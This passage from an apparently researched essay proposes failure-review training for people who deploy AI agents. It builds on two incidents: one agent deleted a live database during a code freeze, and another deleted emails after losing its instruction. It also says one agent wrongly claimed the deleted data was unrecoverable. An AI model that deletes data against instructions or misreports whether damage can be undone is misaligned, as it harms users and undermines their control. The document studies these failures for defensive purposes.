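Compaction is the most obvious explanation for Yue's case, but nothing in the accounts shows that it affected Lemkin's. Agents can also stop following a prohibition without compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites research in which prohibitions became less effective as a conversation got longer. Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours on his app, so this could have happened in his case, but nobody has shown that it did.

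The cases also differ in whether a stop command failed. Yue watched the deletion and could not halt it, while Lemkin found out afterwards. Wang and colleagues use the incidents to illustrate different types of failure: Lemkin's shows users' insufficient control over an agent, and Yue's shows a failed attempt to intervene.

The cases do share a weakness in how the users set up the agents. Each user relied on an instruction alone to prevent actions that the agent's permissions allowed. If Lemkin's agent had had read-only access to the live data, it could not have deleted the database, however it interpreted the freeze. If Yue's agent had had read-only access to her email, losing her instruction would have done little harm. This weakness explains why the deletions were possible, but not why the agents did not follow their instructions.

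VelvetShark, who helps maintain OpenClaw, draws the same lesson in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*. VelvetShark recommends saving lasting rules in files that the agent reloads, but adds that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and that real safety requires limits on what the agent can do. Replit's remedy was such a limit. It separated development databases from live ones, and its agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit.

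A review also needs a comparable use that ended well. In this case, Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. If the agent had permission to delete email there too, the weakness was present all along and caused harm only when she moved to an inbox large enough to trigger compaction.

### A 90-minute session

Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole. Each step draws on research into some other kind of training or review.

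| Minutes | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–12 | Read three situations, each up to the decision |
| 12–20 | Write private predictions with probabilities |
| 20–32 | Learn the outcomes and what investigators or users know about the causes |
| 32–50 | Compare the cases in pairs |
| 50–60 | State the common cause and where it would not apply |
| 60–80 | Look for the same weakness in one of the group's own systems |
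| 80–90 | Assign one change and a date for checking it |

**Presenting the situations.** Participants receive three pages, one each on the database, the real inbox and the test inbox. Each page stops just before the agent starts work, as a business case stops before the manager decides. The facilitator removes names but leaves in some irrelevant facts, such as the $607.70 that Lemkin had spent on top of his subscription, because a page with only relevant facts would give the answer away. Both failures were widely reported, so participants who recognise one should note that on their page, and the facilitator should exclude their prediction for that case from the scores.

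For each situation, participants privately write down the probability that the agent will try to delete something without permission, and a one-line reason. They predict attempts because the accounts disagree about how many emails Yue lost. Writing privately prevents one confident colleague from setting everyone's estimate, and a written number protects against the distorted memories that Fischhoff and Beyth found.

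The facilitator reveals what happened in all three cases and immediately explains what is known about why, since participants who predicted wrongly may otherwise stop paying attention. The explanation should include the doubts about compaction. Participants then give two reasons why the failures might not have happened, which may reduce hindsight bias. For example, Yue's real inbox might have been slightly smaller.

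Pairs compare the two failures, writing down what they have in common and how they differ from the test inbox. In the negotiation experiments, people who compared cases used the lesson more often than people who studied them separately. Many pairs will probably write that the AI ignored its instructions, which is true, but a deployer cannot see that in a proposal. The facilitator can then ask which single change would have prevented both deletions.

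**State the cause and its limits.** The group agrees on one sentence that states the cause, such as "An instruction was all that kept the agent from doing something it had permission to do." Participants then look for cases it does not fit. The Air Canada chatbot could do harm just by answering, so stricter permissions would not have helped. Another example from Wang and colleagues fits only partly. A user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache, and it deleted an entire section of the drive. The agent needed permission to delete files, so the remedy would have been to confine it to one folder. After lessons on GPT-3.5-turbo, people applied what they had learned to subjects where it did not hold, and this step is meant to prevent that kind of mistake.

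**The group then applies the case to a system in use.** If the group runs an agent that schedules appointments for a clinic, participants list everything the agent can do with its current permissions, then mark each action that only an instruction forbids. They might find that the agent can cancel any appointment, although its instructions tell it to ask first. This step prompts participants to apply the case to their own work, which is the kind of hint that Gick and Holyoak's students needed.

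If they find several such actions, they need a way to choose among them. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests considering how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much freedom the agent has. It classes deleting data, sending messages and making payments as irreversible. But Lemkin recovered his data after his agent had told him he couldn't, so a group should test whether an action can be undone instead of assuming the answer. Someone at the clinic should try restoring a cancelled appointment.

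The group assigns one change to one person and sets a date for it. For the clinic, a manager might remove the agent's permission to cancel appointments, then ask it to cancel one in a test calendar to check that the change worked. The next session opens with the result, a step that most of the French hospital conferences did not take consistently.

Each review session covers only one weakness. The students in the spacecraft simulation became more careful only about the function they had seen fail, so later sessions should use other kinds of failure, including cases where the agent had the right permissions and still gave a wrong answer.

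### Scoring the predictions

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how close a set of probabilities came to what happened. For each prediction, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the probability and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

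A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always gives 50% scores 0.25. The table shows invented predictions from three participants.

| | Database (failed) | Real inbox (failed) | Test inbox (went well) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning participant | 60% | 70% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Wary participant | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.28 |
| Trusting participant | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.54 |

The discerning participant's score is (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ÷ 3, or about 0.10. The wary participant was nearly certain about both failures but scored slightly worse than someone who answered 50% every time, because a confident wrong prediction adds so much to the score. Without the test inbox, the wary participant would have had the best score of the three.

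A Brier score, where lower is better, also depends on how many uses fail. If 20 of 100 proposed uses fail, a person who always predicts a 90% chance of failure scores 0.65, and one who always predicts 10% scores 0.17. The second score is much better, though neither person can tell which uses will fail. The fairest comparison is with someone who always predicts the overall failure rate, 20%, and would score 0.16. A group should therefore also calculate d′, counting a prediction above some fixed probability as a flag.

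Three predictions are far too few to judge a participant. A group that scores three predictions at each monthly meeting would have 36 per person after a year, enough to begin to see who can tell failures from successes. The one-line reasons are useful sooner because they can show that someone has learned less than their score implies, as when a participant predicts the database failure because "AI always lies."

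### Checklists, premortems and testing

The same 90 minutes could pay for something else, and the session is only worth holding if it does better than the alternatives.

A checklist takes less time than a failure review. Three questions would have covered the weakness the two incidents shared. Can the agent delete or change anything that matters? Does anything besides an instruction prevent it from doing so? Has anyone tested whether the damage can be undone? A new employee could ask these without knowing about Lemkin or Yue. Checklists have a mixed record in medicine. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a safety checklist. But when David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists, they found no significant fall in deaths. People can tick a box without doing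 the check. A checklist also covers only the failures its writers thought of, so failure reviews may be most useful for finding new questions to add.

In a **premortem**, the leader tells a team to imagine that its project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down why, and the team then reads out the reasons and tries to strengthen the plan. Gary Klein developed the technique and described it in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. He overstated the findings of a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he cited as showing that people identify the reasons for future outcomes 30% better if they imagine that the event has already happened. The study analysed the explanations people gave but didn't establish whether they were correct. Treating the event as certain also seemed to matter more than placing it in the past.

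In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself by having 178 people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than criticising it or listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, as Yue said she had been. But nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment could not show whether the doubts were justified. In signal detection terms, a premortem may only lower the threshold for reporting a problem. Its advantage over a case review is that the team works on its own project from the start, so it doesn't have to transfer lessons from another case.

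**Hands-on testing** gives the most direct evidence about a particular system. A team could copy the database, declare a freeze, give the agent a task that encourages it to make a change, and see what it does. But a successful test can be misleading. Yue's agent passed what amounted to weeks of testing on an inbox too small to trigger the problem, and she wrote that this success had made her overconfident.

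Ordinary performance tests can miss this problem even when they are long enough. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing compaction barely changed the task scores of models that can take in very long texts. But in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore finish its tasks just as well after losing the rules that made it safe to run unattended. A tester has to check separately whether the rules survive, in sessions as long as the real ones.

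A few clean tests also prove little about rare failures. If an agent breaks a rule in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, twenty clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 14%, and sixty rule out rates above about 5%.

For a team about to launch one system with one free hour, the best choice is probably a quick look at the checklist, then testing. A case review makes more sense for people who will judge many proposals for systems that haven't been built, since they have nothing to test. A review could also improve later tests, because someone who knows Yue's story has a reason to fill the test inbox with thousands of messages.

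### Postmortems and exercises in use today

Software companies have reviewed their failures in writing for years. In a blameless postmortem, engineers record what happened, its effects, its causes and the follow-up work, assuming that the people involved acted reasonably given what they knew. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends deciding in advance which incidents require a postmortem, such as any loss of data. Surgeons similarly had to present every complication.

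Google's engineers also use old postmortems for training. In an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, they take roles and re-enact a past incident, and the person who led the original response helps make it realistic. This is one of the closest established practices to a failure review for people who were not involved. But the book reports the company's experience and does not measure whether engineers became better at foreseeing the next outage.

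Organisations also hold exercises on AI incidents, but these mostly cover the response. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a tabletop exercise, in which more than 50 AI experts from government and industry talked through a simulated emergency. It held a second exercise that September and in January 2025 published a playbook on sharing information about AI security incidents. Participants in such exercises practise deciding whom to tell and what to shut down, but they get little practice in deciding whether to approve the agent in the first place.

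Replit's response shows how quickly a developer can act on a single failure. Within 72 hours, according to SaaStr, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases, a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything, and other changes. SaaStr considered these a good start but still saw no way to enforce a true code freeze. Fixing the system can do more than training its users, since customers who had never heard of Lemkin benefited from the separate databases without having to learn anything.

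### A trial of failure review

No experiment has yet followed working deployers from a failure review to their later decisions. One could randomly assign teams to one of three 90-minute sessions: a case review like the one above, hands-on testing of an agent in a safe copy of a real system, or a written guide. All three would cover the same weaknesses, so that only the method differed. Researchers should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because a participant who had studied the cases could easily describe them to a colleague who had been given the guide.

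The test would consist of 40 proposals for systems that none of the participants had seen. Half would fail and half would go well. Within each half, ten would look like the systems in the training and ten would not. A sound proposal might involve another email assistant, this time with read-only access, while a failing one might involve a warehouse agent that is told to ask before canceling orders but can cancel them without approval. If case-review teams flagged the email assistant and missed the warehouse agent, they would have remembered the training case without learning why it failed.

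The researchers would first decide what counts as a failure, then build each proposed system in a test environment and run it 50 times to find out which proposals fail. An agent that breaks no rules in 50 runs could still have a failure rate of up to about 6%, so the "sound" proposals would be relatively safe, not perfectly safe. Participants would estimate the probability that each proposal fails. The researchers would tell all participants that half of the proposals fail, because otherwise the Brier scores would partly measure how well each person guessed that share. The main outcome would be d′, calculated from each participant's estimates.

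The main test should come three months after the session, presented as ordinary work with no mention of the training. The researchers would have to rerun the systems shortly before the test, in case a model update had turned a failing proposal into a sound one. They could also collect each team's real approval decisions during those three months, but there would be too few to compare the groups reliably.

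The number of participants depends on the size of the difference that the trial needs to detect. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of people in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference to be detected (Cohen's d), 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.5 the formula gives about 63, and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the sample raises this to 64. A difference of that size would mean that the average person in the better group beat about 69% of the other group.

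Colleagues tend to give similar answers, so eight people from one team provide less information than eight strangers. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of variation that lies between teams. With teams of m people and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as many people. For teams of eight and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.35, which raises the number of people needed per group from 64 to about 87, or 11 teams.

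| Difference to detect (d) | People per group if independent | People per group in teams of eight | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 87 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 176 | 238 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 253 | 342 | 43 |

Three groups of 11 teams would include 264 people. If each person spent 90 minutes in a session and two hours on the test, the trial would take 924 hours of staff time, which is feasible for a large hospital group or a government department. But some people will leave within three months or ignore the test. If a quarter did, each group would need about 116 people at the start, or 15 teams. The analysis would also lose some precision with so few teams, so adding one or two more teams per group would be prudent.

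A difference of 0.5 may be too much to expect. Debriefs had an average effect of 0.67, but they dealt with people's own performance, and researchers usually measured the effect in less than three months. This trial would also compare the case review with two other active methods, either of which might work. If the true difference between case review and hands-on testing were 0.25, a trial with 11 teams per group would probably miss it, and readers could wrongly conclude that the methods were equally good.

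Three similar averages would also be hard to interpret because all the methods might have helped equally, or none might have helped. A fourth group of 11 teams could show which happened by taking the three-month test before receiving the training.
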